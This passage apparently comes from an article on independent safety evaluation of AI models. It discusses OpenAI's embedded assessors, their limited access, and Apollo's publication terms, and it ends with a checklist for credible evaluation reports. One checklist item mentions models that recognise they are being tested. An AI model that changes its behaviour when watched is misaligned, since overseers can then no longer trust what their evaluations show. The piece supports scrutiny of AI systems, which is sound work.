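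Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that such assessors would have "employee-like access". WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. She argues that employees help assessors find blind spots. The GPT-4o case supports her, because the important evidence was a remark by a few testers, which a dashboard of test scores would not have included. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the arrangement to deepen.

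Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also restrict what it can publish. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may state that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and may explain how the missing information weakens its conclusions.

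### What a credible report contains

Whether the report comes from a developer or an outside tester, a reader should look for:

- the exact version tested, its safeguards and standing instructions, and any differences from what the public will use
- the number and source of the prompts, and whether the model trained on anything similar
- the number of outputs and of confirmed failures in each category, with a range of uncertainty
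- the screener's recall and false positive rate on this model's outputs, and the number of human labels behind them
- how many flagged and unflagged outputs people read, and what they did when they disagreed
- results for the previous model on the same test, including the categories that got worse
- the limits set beforehand, any exceptions, and who approved them
- signs that the model knew it was being tested
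- what outside testers could not see or publish
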